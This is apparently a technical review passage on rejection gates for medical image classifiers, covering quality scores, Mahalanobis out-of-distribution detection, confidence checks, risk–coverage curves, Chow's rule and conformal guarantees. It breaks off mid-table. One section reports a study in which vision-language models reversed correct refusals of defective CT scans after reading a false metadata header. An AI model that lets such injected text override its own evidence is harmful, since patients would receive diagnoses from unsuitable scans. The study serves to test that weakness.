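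EyeQ, a public dataset of retinal photographs, labels each image Good, Usable or Reject. In *Quality assessment of colour fundus and fluorescein angiography images using deep learning*, König, Seeböck and colleagues trained a network on other photographs and tested it on EyeQ. Its accuracy was 91% when they left out the Usable images, 82% when they counted them as poor and 76% when they counted them as good. A clinic can't leave out its borderline photographs, so the 91% figure overstates the accuracy to expect from a working gate. The network also gives separate scores for contrast, focus, illumination, and shadow and reflection, so the operator can see what to fix.

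According to *Deep learning from “passive feeding” to “selective eating” of real-world data*, all earlier classifiers for ultra-widefield retinal images had been developed and evaluated on good images alone. *DeepFundus* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the most detailed gates for retinal photographs, with 13 models that assess position, illumination and clarity, both for the whole image and for regions such as the macula and optic disc. On 44,712 photographs from across China, the overall model had an AUC of 0.949 for detecting poor quality. It caught 94.6% of the poor photographs but also flagged 15.8% of the good ones.

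Liu and colleagues checked whether ratings from their quality model, DeepFundus, predicted the errors of a certified disease classifier, which most developers of quality models don't do. The classifier detected drusen, deposits under the retina that are an early sign of age-related macular degeneration. It found 85.3% of the cases among photographs that DeepFundus rated good and 49.4% among those it rated poor. Specificity was about the same in both groups (97.5% and 98.1%), so poor quality mainly led to missed disease. Overall accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 91.4%, because most of the photographs showed no drusen. The gate was useful, but the published percentages imply that it rated roughly a third of the photographs as poor.

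One of the 13 models separates blur with a technical cause, which a retake can fix, from blur due to a cloudy eye, which it can't. To create the labels, the researchers checked 1,655 unclear photographs against separate microscope images of the same eyes, and attributed 514 to cloudiness and 1,141 to technique. The model's AUC on external data was 0.953. Its sensitivity was 89.7%, but the confidence interval was wide, from 73.6% to 96.4%.

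Swelling of the optic disc can also look like blur, because it softens the disc's outline even in a focused photograph. Dan Milea of the Singapore Eye Research Institute expected this to cause false rejections, but the American Academy of Ophthalmology reports that his team's system judged these photographs correctly.

*Point-of-Care AI for Chest X-Rays Accurately Classifies Optimal and Suboptimal Chest Radiographs* (MedImaging International, 2023) describes a similar model for radiography from Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard, based on 3,278 X-rays from five sites. The model detects missing anatomy, obscured anatomy, wrong exposure, low lung volume and a rotated patient, with AUCs from 0.87 to 0.94. One chest radiologist provided the labels, so the model may have learned that person's standards.

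A newer approach needs no quality labels. Wang et al. (2026), in *EFIQA*, trained a network to fill in hidden parts of the retina and used it to find places where blood vessels should be visible but aren't. They then trained a small add-on to a large pretrained model to map those places. They report that this method did better on external datasets than models trained on human labels. A developer would still have to check it on eyes in which disease, rather than bad technique, has hidden the vessels.

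A quality gate that perfectly imitated human graders would still pass the sharp-kernel CT scans on which the nodule program in the first section failed, because radiologists used such scans themselves.

### Distance from the training images

Detectors of unfamiliar images, also called out-of-distribution detectors, compare each new image with the training images. They don't need images labeled as good or bad.

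The comparison uses the classifier's own features. As an image passes through a neural network, each layer turns it into a list of numbers that summarise edges, textures or shapes. Images that the network treats as similar have similar lists, so each image becomes a point in a feature space. The most common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which Anthony and Kamnitsas set out as follows:

1. Pass the training images through the network and record the list of features, z, for each.
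2. For every class c, such as "fluid" and "no fluid", calculate the average list μ_c and the covariance matrix Σ_c, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together.
3. For a new image, calculate its distance from each class, D_c = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c), and take the smallest.
4. Reject the image if that distance exceeds a threshold.

The matrix Σ_c gives a deviation more weight when the training images vary little in that direction. For example, two uncorrelated features might have averages of 10 and 5 and variances of 4 and 1. An image at (14, 5) is 4 above average on the first feature, so its distance is 4²/4 = 4. An image at (10, 9) is 4 above average on the second, so its distance is 4²/1 = 16. With a threshold of 9, the gate would accept the first image and reject the second.

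In an early medical application, *FRODO* (2019) used the distance with a model for frontal chest X-rays to reject side views and images that weren't chest X-rays. A side view can be sharp, so it would pass a quality-score check.

Subtler changes are harder to detect, and the result depends on which layer supplies the features. When detecting X-rays that showed pacemakers, Anthony and Kamnitsas got an AUC of 0.57 at the last hidden layer, where researchers usually measure the distance, and 0.75 at the best layer. They needed pacemaker X-rays to identify the best layer, and it was different for another kind of unfamiliar image, so a developer can't optimise the choice for images that nobody has anticipated.

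*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest comparison, covering 24 detection methods on tissue slides, keyhole surgery and brain MRI. In some of its tests, the images differed from the training images mainly in how they were taken, which is what a gate for acquisition variability has to detect. The table gives AUCs for four of the methods on those tests. "Nearest neighbours" measures the distance to the closest training images, and "softmax confidence" is the probability that the classifier assigns to its chosen class.

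| Method | Tissue slides: other scanners | Surgery: smoke in the picture | Brain MRI: another scanner or sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, many layers | 0.99 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Mahalanobis, one late layer | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that the changed images tended to look more normal than the ordinary ones. Most methods barely distinguished one pathology scanner from another, and only the version of Mahalanobis distance that used many layers did well. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that its results may be misleading because it relies on early layers, which respond to colours and edges. It did much worse when the slides came from the same scanner but showed a different type of cancer. That sensitivity to colours and edges is an advantage in a gate against unfamiliar scanners, but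 the method also needed examples of unfamiliar images to set its weights. A high AUC also doesn't show whether the classifier was less accurate on images from the other scanners.

The classifier was identifying surgical instruments, and the smoke often drifted through other parts of the picture. The smoke may therefore have barely changed the features, which would explain the results. Smoke away from the instruments may not have affected the prediction either.

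*Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, similarly reports that Mahalanobis methods tend to do well when the context of an image changes and poorly when the image shows an unseen kind of disease. A gate built on them can therefore reject the wrong type of scan but accept a familiar-looking scan of a condition that the classifier was never trained on.

### The classifier's own confidence

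The last kind of check uses the classifier's prediction. In the simplest version, the gate rejects an image if its score is too close to the decision threshold. With the mammography threshold of 23 described earlier, scores of 22 and 24 would be too close, but 2 and 90 would not.

A second measure is how much several predictions for the same image disagree. The developer can obtain these predictions by training several classifiers (an ensemble), running one classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off (Monte Carlo dropout), or showing it slightly altered copies of the image (test-time augmentation). Suppose that five classifiers give probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 for one image, and all give 0.62 for another. The average is 0.62 for both images, but the standard deviation is 0.31 for the first and zero for the second. A limit on disagreement would reject the first image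 and accept the second.

These methods take more computation and should in principle find more errors. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) tested nine confidence scores on six medical image datasets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs. None of the advanced scores consistently beat plain softmax confidence at separating correct predictions from wrong ones. Ensembles made the classifier more accurate but didn't detect its remaining errors more consistently. The AUC for detecting errors was above 0.75 on every dataset, but at a threshold that rejected 20% of correct predictions, many errors still got through.

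Overconfidence alone doesn't make a gate worse at detecting errors, though the gate needs a different threshold. In a simulation, Bernhardt and colleagues compressed accurate confidence values into the range from 0.9 to 1.0, and the AUC for detecting errors stayed at 0.82 because the ranking of the cases hadn't changed. The gate misses errors when the classifier's confidence in them is high relative to other cases.

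Classifiers often assign high probabilities to unfamiliar images. In surgical tests by Gutbrod and colleagues, the classifier's "grasper" labels had an average probability of 79% on ordinary pictures and 94% on pictures from robotic operations with different instruments.

Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, measured silent failures, in which a classifier is wrong but confident. They rejected the least confident cases one by one and averaged the error rate of the remaining cases over all rejection rates. With softmax confidence on chest X-rays, this average was 15.3% for images from familiar sources, 18.6% after added blur, noise and other damage, and 23.1% for images from a source missing from the training data. For skin lesions, it rose from 0.5% to 49.3% when the test used types of lesion that the classifier hadn't learned.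 Monte Carlo dropout was slightly better than the other methods overall, but they concluded that no score prevented silent failures reliably.

One of their dermatology examples shows why a gate needs more than a confidence check. Brightening the picture of a malignant lesion made the skin look smoother and lighter, as it does around benign lesions, and the classifier's prediction changed from uncertain to confident but wrong. A confidence check would accept that image, but an exposure check might reject it.

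Softmax confidence is a reasonable way to find errors among familiar images but a poor way to find unfamiliar ones. This explains why it is hard to beat in one body of evidence and among the worst methods in the other. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) draws the same distinction in its literature review, which reports that feature distances mainly target unfamiliar inputs and that elaborate confidence scores rarely improve on simple ones for detecting errors.

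### What rejection did for chest X-rays

Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Pathology Chest X-Ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, tested whether withholding doubtful predictions makes the remaining ones better. Their classifier gives a probability p for each of four findings: an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs (effusion), fluid in the lungs (oedema) and consolidation, where something other than air fills part of the lung. They measured doubt by entropy:

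H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at 0.693, when p is 0.5, and falls to 0.325 when p is 0.9. The thresholds, set on separate images, ranged from 0.58 to 0.69. A threshold of 0.58 withholds predictions when p is between about 0.27 and 0.73, while one of 0.69 withholds them only when p is between about 0.46 and 0.54.

Across three datasets and four findings, the AUC on the remaining predictions rose in eight cases and fell in four. The largest gain was for oedema in the PadChest dataset, from 0.756 to 0.788, with 15% of predictions withheld. The largest loss was for consolidation in the NIH dataset, from 0.733 to 0.680, although the gate withheld 43% of predictions. Removing predictions near 0.5 leaves confident mistakes in place, and if there are many of them, performance can be worse on the remaining predictions than on the full set.

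The gate also exceeded its default rejection cap of 25% on the NIH images, where it withheld 46% of predictions for effusion. On MIMIC-CXR it withheld at most 3%, and the AUC rose by about half a point or less.

The paper's main result is that entropy-based rejection raised the average AUC from 0.79 to 0.83, but the four values behind the higher figure (0.79, 0.86, 0.79 and 0.77) average 0.80. The AUC for consolidation fell from 0.87 to 0.77. Another method, which withholds a prediction if a confidence interval around it includes 0.5, averages 0.79, not the stated 0.81, which is no real improvement on the classifier without rejection.

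As Aperstein and colleagues describe the rule, the gate accepts an image if at least one of the four predictions is confident. This is a design flaw to avoid, because a confident "no enlarged heart" would let through a doubtful answer about effusion. They do report separate rejection rates for each finding, and it is safer to withhold answers one finding at a time.

### Vision-language models as quality checkers

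A vision-language model takes images and text and replies in text, so a developer can describe the quality standard in words instead of training a model on labelled images. For example, the chest X-ray gate in *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* passes an image only if the vision-language model MedGemma 1.5 classifies it as an assessable chest X-ray, rates the visibility of the anatomy at 3 or more out of 4, and rates artefacts at 1 or less.

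*Same Evidence, Different Verdicts* (Avelar, 2026) found a serious weakness in such checks. The study used 60 pairs of CT series from a lung screening trial, each pair reconstructed from the same examination. Avelar removed slices in three ways, so that the two series no longer covered the same anatomy or one had a gap, and asked models to admit or refuse each pair from a picture. The positions of the slices determined the correct answer. The models also received a one-line header summary that falsely described the pair as complete, either with the picture or after they had answered.

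The table covers only the defective pairs that a model had rejected from the picture alone, and gives the percentage it then accepted. The first number in each cell is for pictures that showed both series on a common scale, with missing parts in black. The second is for a harder display, in which the model had to infer the defect from the anatomy and position labels.

| Model | False header with the picture | False header after the answer | After the answer, with a warning |
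|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-VL | 43 / 97 | 100 / 100 | 1 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 / 35 | 91 / 99 | 1 / 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 / 1 | 21 / 74 | 0 / 0 |

Each comparison used the same picture and header and changed only their order. Asking the models to confirm their decision reversed none of 1,072 correct refusals, so being asked again can't explain the effect. All three models also reversed every correct decision to admit a complete pair when they were then given a false header listing slices as missing.

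The one-sentence warning to trust the image if it disagreed with the header prevented most of the wrong admissions, but Haiku still refused 95–96% of complete pairs when the header falsely reported missing slices. The main pattern held on 24 unedited pairs with real differences in coverage. But the header summaries were artificial, and each model saw only one plane of each scan.

Several models failed even without a header. Llama-3.2-11B and MedGemma 1.5 admitted at least 96% of the defective pairs, while Muse-Glimmer-30B and Qwen3-VL-8B refused nearly every good one. MedGemma may still be able to judge chest X-ray quality, but a developer shouldn't assume so after its failure on CT coverage. A simple program that compared the two halves of the picture missed only 1 of 360 artificial defects. Avelar doesn't recommend vision-language models for this job.

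When a job needs a model, the safest design gives the model only the image and checks the header's metadata with separate rules. If the model must receive both the image and the header, Avelar recommends testing it with contradictory metadata, delivered in the same order as in the real system.

### Combining the checks

Most gates need several checks because each misses faults that another can catch. The simplest combination rejects an image if any check fails. Anthony and Kamnitsas applied this rule to four distance detectors at different depths of the network and tested it on two kinds of unfamiliar image. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for a single weighted score. They tuned the thresholds on the same two kinds of image, so they present the result as an upper bound.

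When a gate rejects every image that fails any check, false rejections can accumulate. If three checks each wrongly reject 5% of suitable images and their mistakes are independent, the gate wrongly rejects 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, of suitable images. The total would be 5% if all three checks wrongly rejected the same images, and 15% if their mistakes never overlapped. To keep the total at 5% with independent mistakes, each check could wrongly reject only about 1.7%.

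The overlap between checks also determines what an extra check contributes. A dark photograph may fail the exposure limit, the sharpness limit and the learned quality score, so the third check adds few false rejections but also catches little that the others missed. A distance detector added to a quality score is more likely to catch faults the score misses, but also to reject good images the score would accept. An unreliable check is especially harmful in this arrangement. When the three models in the table were given a picture of a complete pair with a header that wrongly listed slices as missing, they refused all 120 pictures.

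Rejecting an image only when it fails both of two checks reduces wrongful rejections but lets more unsuitable images through. For example, if each check wrongly rejects 5% of suitable images and catches 80% of unsuitable ones, and their mistakes are independent, the pair wrongly rejects only 0.25% but catches only 64%.

A compromise is to merge the scores into one. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) describes a logistic formula that weights the classifier's margin (the distance of its score from the decision threshold) and its disagreement across altered copies of the image. The gate can then reject an image that is mildly doubtful on both measures, even if neither alone would justify rejection. But a strong score can also offset a weak one, so a merged score is unsuitable for absolute limits. Device and format rules should stay separate,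 because a scan from an unlisted scanner shouldn't pass just because the classifier is confident.

When one failed check is enough to reject an image, the order of the checks changes the reason given but not which images are rejected. The face-photograph system stops at the first failure and records only that reason, which saves computing time when sorting an archive. In a clinic, stopping early can waste a retake, because an operator told only about the framing may not fix the blur. The gate should therefore run all its quick checks and report every fault at once.

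A developer can find the gate's final false-rejection rate by running the complete gate on images from inside the acceptance range and counting the rejections. The rate can't be calculated from the checks' separate rates without knowing how their mistakes overlap. The developer should then repeat the count with each check removed in turn, and leave out any check whose removal lets through more good images but none on which the classifier fails.

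## Setting the threshold: fewer errors against fewer patients served

Most checks in a gate produce a score, so the developer has to choose the score below which the gate rejects an image. A stricter threshold lowers the classifier's error rate by limiting it to images it handles well, but leaves more patients without an answer. The threshold that gives the classifier its best measured performance isn't always the one that finds the most disease, because the number of cases found also depends on what happens to the patients whose images are rejected.

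### Drawing the risk–coverage curve

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes the risk–coverage curve as selective risk plotted against coverage. Selective risk is the share of accepted images on which the classifier is wrong.

To draw the curve, the developer runs the classifier on images with a known diagnosis and sorts them from the best gate score to the worst. The developer then accepts the images one at a time in that order, and each one adds a point to the curve. In the invented example below, the classifier is wrong on the 4th, 7th, 9th and 10th of ten images.

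| Images accepted, best score first | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 100% | 4 | 40% |

Risk usually rises with coverage, but it dips whenever the gate accepts more images that the classifier gets right, as happens here when coverage goes from four images to six. The low-coverage end of a real curve is unreliable because it is based on few images.

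A single error rate can hide missed disease, just as overall accuracy can. For patients whose images are accepted, it is better to draw separate curves for the share of diseased patients the classifier misses (one minus accepted-image sensitivity) and the share of healthy patients it falsely flags.

The curve also shows a running average, which hides how bad the images near the threshold are. *A cross-modal generative model for incomplete and degraded prostate MRI* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a curve for an unusual gate, which screens MRI images that a program generated or restored because the originals were missing or damaged. The middle column below gives the paper's figures for the share of kept images that weren't usable for diagnosis, and the last column is calculated from them.

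| Images kept, lowest predicted risk first | Unusable among all kept | Unusable among the quarter just added |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% | 4% |
| 50% | 8% | 12% |
| 75% | 14% | 26% |
| 100% | 21% | 42% |

Moving from 75% to 100% coverage raises the average by only seven points, but 42% of the added images are unusable. The other 58% are usable, and a gate set at 75% coverage would reject them. Moving a threshold changes the outcome only for the images it newly admits or rejects, so the last column is the one to use when setting it.

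### Chow's rule

Chow's classic rule from 1970 is to reject an image when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from rejecting. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) formalize this rule in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. For each image x, the program calculates the expected loss for every possible answer and rejects the image if the lowest of these, r(x), is greater than the loss from rejection, ε.

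Suppose that a missed disease carries a penalty of 20, a false alarm 1 and a rejection 0.5. If the probability of disease is p, the expected penalty is 20p for answering "no disease" and 1 − p for answering "disease". Answering "no disease" has a lower expected penalty than rejecting when p is below 2.5%, and answering "disease" does when p is above 50%. The gate rejects every image between these two thresholds. At p = 10%, the classifier assigns a 90% probability to the patient being healthy, and a plain confidence check would probably accept the image. Chow's rule rejects it because the two answers have expected penalties of 2 and 0.9, both higher than the 0.5 for rejecting.

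When every error has a cost of 1, the rule simplifies to rejecting an image if its highest class probability is no more than 1 minus the cost of rejection. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives this rule with a rejection cost that can vary from case to case. This suits a clinic, where the cost is low while the patient is still in the chair and much higher after they have gone home.

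Geifman and El-Yaniv argue that meaningful costs for errors and rejections are hard to work out in many applications, and Franc and colleagues add that the two may not even share a unit. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) sets out two ways to avoid stating a cost. The developer can cap the selective risk and accept as many images as the cap allows, or fix a minimum coverage and make the risk as low as possible.

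Franc and colleagues prove that all three approaches lead to a gate that ranks images by expected error and rejects those above a cutoff. Only the cutoff differs. A risk cap applies to the average across accepted images, so it admits some images that are worse than the cap. On the prostate images, a 14% cap would admit the quarter in which 26% were unusable. Of the three approaches, only Chow's rule can account for what happens to rejected patients, by including it in the cost of rejection.

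### From a quality score to an expected error

Chow's rule needs the probability of each diagnosis, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that nobody has exact probabilities in practice. A classifier's probabilities are a rough substitute. Developers can improve them by calibration, which aims to ensure that, for example, about 80% of cases given an 80% probability of a condition have it. In *Filtering instances and rejecting predictions to obtain reliable models in healthcare* (2025), Valeriano, Kohan Marzagão and colleagues calibrate their classifiers by passing the outputs through a fitted S-shaped curve before applying a threshold.

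A quality score isn't a probability of anything. A sharpness value of 1,250 or a quality rating of 0.6 doesn't tell the developer how often the classifier errs on such images, so there is nothing to compare with the cost of rejection. The developer has to measure the link:

1. Score a set of images with known diagnoses, and sort them into groups by score.
2. Run the classifier and calculate its sensitivity and specificity in each group.
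3. Check that errors become rarer as the score improves.
4. Place the threshold where the measured error crosses the limit.

The third step can fail if the score doesn't put images in the same order as their expected error. Franc and colleagues call a score that does so "proper", and a score can measure quality very well without being proper. For example, a sharpness score would probably rate sharp-kernel CT scans above medium-soft ones, although the nodule program in the study by Mao and colleagues flagged far fewer of the important scans with the sharp kernel. Any threshold on that score would then reject medium-soft scans before sharp-kernel ones, which is the wrong order for this program.

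If the order is wrong, the developer can train a second model to predict the classifier's errors directly. Franc and colleagues describe two ways to do this that work for any classifier, even one whose inner workings are hidden. The simpler way fits a regression to the classifier's losses on labelled examples. It needs many images on which the classifier failed, which may be scarce if the classifier is accurate.

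### When the stricter gate finds fewer patients

In this invented example, 1,000 people with a disease attend screening and the developer has sorted their images into three groups.

| Image quality | Diseased patients | Classifier's sensitivity | Patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 850 | 92% | 782 |
| Marginal | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Poor | 50 | 50% | 25 |

With no gate, the classifier finds 887 of the 1,000. The next table compares this result with the results for two gates. The last three columns give the total number of patients found if the fallback finds 40%, 60% or 90% of the diseased patients the gate rejects. The fallback finds a rejected patient only if the patient attends and is correctly diagnosed.

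| Gate | Flagged among accepted | Accepted-image sensitivity | Found, fallback 40% | Found, fallback 60% | Found, fallback 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 887 of 1,000 | 88.7% | 887 | 887 | 887 |
| Rejects poor images | 862 of 950 | 90.7% | 882 | 892 | 907 |
| Rejects poor and marginal images | 782 of 850 | 92.0% | 842 | 872 | 917 |

At a fallback of 60%, the programme finds five more patients by rejecting the poor images than it does with no gate. Rejecting the marginal images too raises sensitivity on accepted images further, to 92%, but the programme then finds 20 fewer patients than with the milder gate and 15 fewer than with no gate.

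The reason is simple. Take a group of n diseased patients in which the classifier's sensitivity is s, and let f be the share that the fallback would find. Accepting the group finds n × s patients and rejecting it finds n × f, so rejection changes the total by

n × (f − s)

For the poor images this is 50 × (0.6 − 0.5) = +5, and for the marginal ones 100 × (0.6 − 0.8) = −20. The gate should therefore reject a group only if the fallback finds more than the classifier would. The group's size affects how much is gained or lost, but not which choice is better.

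Rejecting a group of images raises accepted-image sensitivity whenever the classifier is less sensitive on that group than on the images that remain, whatever happens to the patients whose images were rejected. A developer who sets the threshold to maximise this figure will keep tightening the gate, and the published sensitivity will improve even as the programme misses more disease.

If the gate gives a continuous score, the threshold belongs at the score where sensitivity among images with scores close to it equals f. Average sensitivity over all accepted images is higher, so using it would put the threshold in the wrong place.

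The example counts every flagged patient as found, but people with a positive result miss appointments too. If only 80% of them attend, the classifier finds 40% of the poor group and 64% of the marginal one. The fallback figure is 60%, so the decisions stay the same, but if attendance among flagged patients drops below 75%, rejecting the marginal group becomes the better choice. The programme has to count patients at the same point for both f and s, preferably at the final diagnosis, and measure attendance for each group.

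If staff can retake images, a gate may need two thresholds, a strict one for requesting a retake and a looser one for final rejection. Suppose staff rephotograph the marginal patients, half of the new images are good, and the gate sends the other patients to the fallback. The programme then finds 0.5 × 92% + 0.5 × 60% = 76% of the group, less than the 80% it would find by accepting the first images. If the gate instead accepts the marginal image whenever the retake is no better, the programme finds 0.5 × 92% + 0.5 × 80% = 86%. The 86% assumes that the classifier does as well on good retakes as on other good images, which the developer would have to check.

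### False alarms and cost

Rejecting poor images finds more disease, but it can also send more healthy people to specialists. Suppose that the same programme screens 9,000 people without the disease, that 450 of them have poor images, and that the classifier wrongly flags 20% of those. If the gate accepts the poor images, 90 healthy people go to a specialist. If it rejects them and rejection means referral, all 450 go. The programme then finds five more cases but makes 360 more unnecessary referrals, or 72 for each extra case.

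That may be worthwhile for a disease that causes blindness within a year but not for one that progresses slowly. It also depends on whether the clinic can absorb the referrals without delaying people who have already received a positive result. Rejecting the marginal images would add more unnecessary referrals while finding fewer cases.

To include costs, let a group contain D diseased and H healthy patients, and let q be the share of the healthy ones whom the classifier wrongly flags. If finding a case is worth v, a false alarm costs a and rejecting a healthy person costs c, the net gain from rejecting the group is

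v × D × (f − s) − H × (c − a × q)

This calculation leaves out appointments for people who do have the disease. With c and a both equal to 1, the net benefit of rejecting the poor images is 5v − 360, which is positive only if finding a case is worth more than avoiding 72 false alarms. If rejecting someone is only a tenth as bad as a false alarm, perhaps because a nurse can examine them on the spot, the net benefit is 5v + 45. Rejection is then worthwhile for the avoided false alarms alone.

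Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, use a similar formula for models that classify skin lesions. They assign penalties to a wrong answer, a vague answer that lists many diagnoses, and a deferral to a human. They leave the values to the hospital, since these depend on clinical preferences and on how many cases its staff can review. Choosing the operating point with a high penalty for deferral lowered the deferral rate on new data by an average of 15 percentage points.

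### What a statistical guarantee covers

A threshold chosen on a few hundred images may look safe by luck. Statistical methods can allow for this, and Geifman and El-Yaniv give one that works with any fixed classifier and any score:

1. Choose the highest acceptable error rate, r*, and the probability, δ, with which the promise may fail.
2. Sort m labelled images by score, try a threshold in the middle, and count the accepted images and the errors among them.
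3. Calculate an upper bound, b, on the true error rate. This is the rate at which so few errors would occur with a probability of only δ/k, where k is the number of thresholds the search will try.
4. If b is below r*, loosen the threshold, and otherwise tighten it. Halve the remaining range each time until the search ends, after about log₂ m steps.

When the classifier makes no errors on n accepted images, the bound is easy to calculate:

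b = 1 − (δ/k)^(1/n)

With 1,000 labelled images, the search takes 10 steps. At δ = 5%, if the classifier makes no errors on 100 accepted images, its error rate is guaranteed only to be below 5.2%. With no errors on 500, that bound falls to 1.1%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs on which their classifier was wrong about 6.5% of the time. They used about 5,000 images to set the threshold and another 5,000 to check it. With a target error rate of 1% and a δ of 0.1%, the gate accepted 78.6% of the test images, and the classifier was wrong on 0.92% of those. With a target of 5%, the gate accepted 96.0%, and the error rate was 4.86%. They also warn that the guarantee holds for any score but isn't always useful, because the bound can end up far from the target if the score ranks images badly.

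These figures are overall error rates. To guarantee a given sensitivity, the developer would run the same procedure only on patients with the disease, which requires many more images when the disease is rare.

Conformal risk control, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, limits an average loss. For a gate, the loss could be 1 when the gate accepts a diseased patient's image and the classifier then clears the patient, and 0 otherwise. The developer counts such misses among n diseased patients at each threshold, and takes the loosest threshold at which

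(misses + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 diseased patients and a limit, α, of 10%, the threshold may allow at most nine misses, because (9 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 10%. The 1 added to the misses counts the next patient as a miss, to be safe. With fewer than nine diseased patients, even zero misses would not meet the limit.

The method works here because tightening the gate cannot add a miss. It doesn't work for the error rate among accepted images, which can rise when the gate rejects an image the classifier got right. In the ten-image example, accepting four images instead of six raised this error rate from 17% to 25%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that in such cases the average loss can exceed the limit by almost any amount.

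A later paper offers a looser promise. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that the accuracy on accepted images is at least

1 − α − 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] ÷ (n + 1)

K is the largest number of positions the threshold moves in the sorted list of images when the developer removes any one image. The developer can estimate its average, E[K], by resampling. If n is 999, α is 10% and E[K] is 5, the guarantee weakens from 90% to 89.1%. This drop should be small when the score ranks errors well.

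The two kinds of guarantee differ in what they cover. The bound from Geifman and El-Yaniv applies to the particular threshold that the developer ends up with, except with probability δ. Conformal risk control holds on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the choice of calibration images. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a limit of 10% on the share of each gut polyp that a program failed to outline, and repeated the calibration on 1,000 random splits of the data. The average was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so a hospital that calibrated once could easily see 11%. (Some of that spread comes from the limited number of test images.)

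A gate that rejected every patient would satisfy the conformal limit, because it would never accept a patient and then miss them. Any report of the guarantee therefore also has to give the measured share of patients that the fallback finds.

Both methods also require the clinic's images to come from the same population as the calibration images. For conformal methods the condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together would make no statistical difference. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) points out that practical settings may violate this condition. A new camera violates it, and a change in the mix of patients can too. In the worked example, suppose that a second clinic has 600 good, 300 marginal and 100 poor images among its 1,000 diseased patients. With the same classifier and the gate that rejects poor images, accepted-image sensitivity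 drops from 90.7% at the first clinic to 88.0% at the second, which would break a promise of 90% even though sensitivity within each group hasn't changed.

This limits how much a guarantee can help with acquisition variability. The guarantee covers images like those the developer already has, but a gate is largely meant to handle images that differ from them. Fixed rules can reject some of these, such as images from an unlisted scanner, but the guarantee no longer holds for any shift that gets past the gate.

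### An average that hides one disease

Even without distribution shift, a guarantee about average performance can hold while the classifier fails on one disease. Many conformal methods return a prediction set, a list of diagnoses that should include the true one with a stated probability. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) combines prediction sets with a gate, using one threshold to accept or reject images and a second to set how many diagnoses to list for each accepted image.

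Akhtar and Tanveer tested such methods on skin lesions, calibrating them on one public dataset and testing them on others. With a model called BiomedCLIP and an existing conformal method, the prediction sets included the true diagnosis for 96.4% of accepted cases in the second dataset, above the target of 95%. For actinic keratosis, a sun-damaged patch that can turn into cancer, the figure was 77.0%. In one case the model favoured an ordinary mole, and its two-item list left out the keratosis that a biopsy had confirmed. (They call these percentages "coverage", which here means that the list contains the right answer and has nothing to do with the share of images accepted.)

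Their remedy gives a separate, more generous threshold to any disease that did badly on validation images or had too few to judge. This raised the figure for actinic keratosis to 97.0%, but the average list grew from 5.95 to 6.27 of the seven possible diagnoses, and the gate deferred 20.3% of cases. A list that rules out, on average, fewer than one of the seven diagnoses is of little use to a dermatologist, as Akhtar and Tanveer largely concede. They also state that the formal guarantee doesn't extend to the new datasets, so the 97.0% is only an observed result.

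Ordinary reject options carry the same risk. Valeriano and colleagues warn that overall accuracy can hide a decline in performance on the rarer class. A gate for diabetic retinopathy could meet its overall target while rejecting or missing most cases of a less common eye disease, so the developer should calculate sensitivity and rejection rates for each disease the classifier reports.

Each disease can have its own threshold if there are enough cases of each. Aperstein and colleagues tried both shared and disease-specific thresholds for chest X-rays. Only 1.6% of their 122,830 images showed oedema, compared with 9.7% that showed an enlarged heart. A smaller hospital might have only a few dozen cases of oedema, and replacing one or two of those patients with others could change the threshold a lot.

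### Fixing the threshold, then moving it to another hospital

The developer should choose the threshold on one set of images, record it, and only then test it on another. A developer who can change the threshold after seeing the test results can raise the sensitivity on accepted images by rejecting more images. In the worked example, they could pick the strictest gate afterwards and report 92%. Even when done in good faith, choosing the threshold on the test images tends to overstate performance, as with the lowered threshold for Philips mammograms. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for this by dividing δ by the number of thresholds tried, but a developer who adjusts the threshold informally does not.

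Akhtar and Tanveer use one portion of the data to choose the rejection score, a second to calibrate it and a third to calibrate the prediction sets, and they keep the test datasets out of all three. Each portion needs its own labelled images, which leaves fewer rare cases for each step.

Ma and colleagues describe unusually clearly how they applied a threshold at other hospitals. They compared thresholds from 0.2 to 0.7 on validation images, chose 0.50, and used it without adjustment at three hospitals with scanners from three manufacturers.

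| Setting | Images kept | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own test images | – | 50% |
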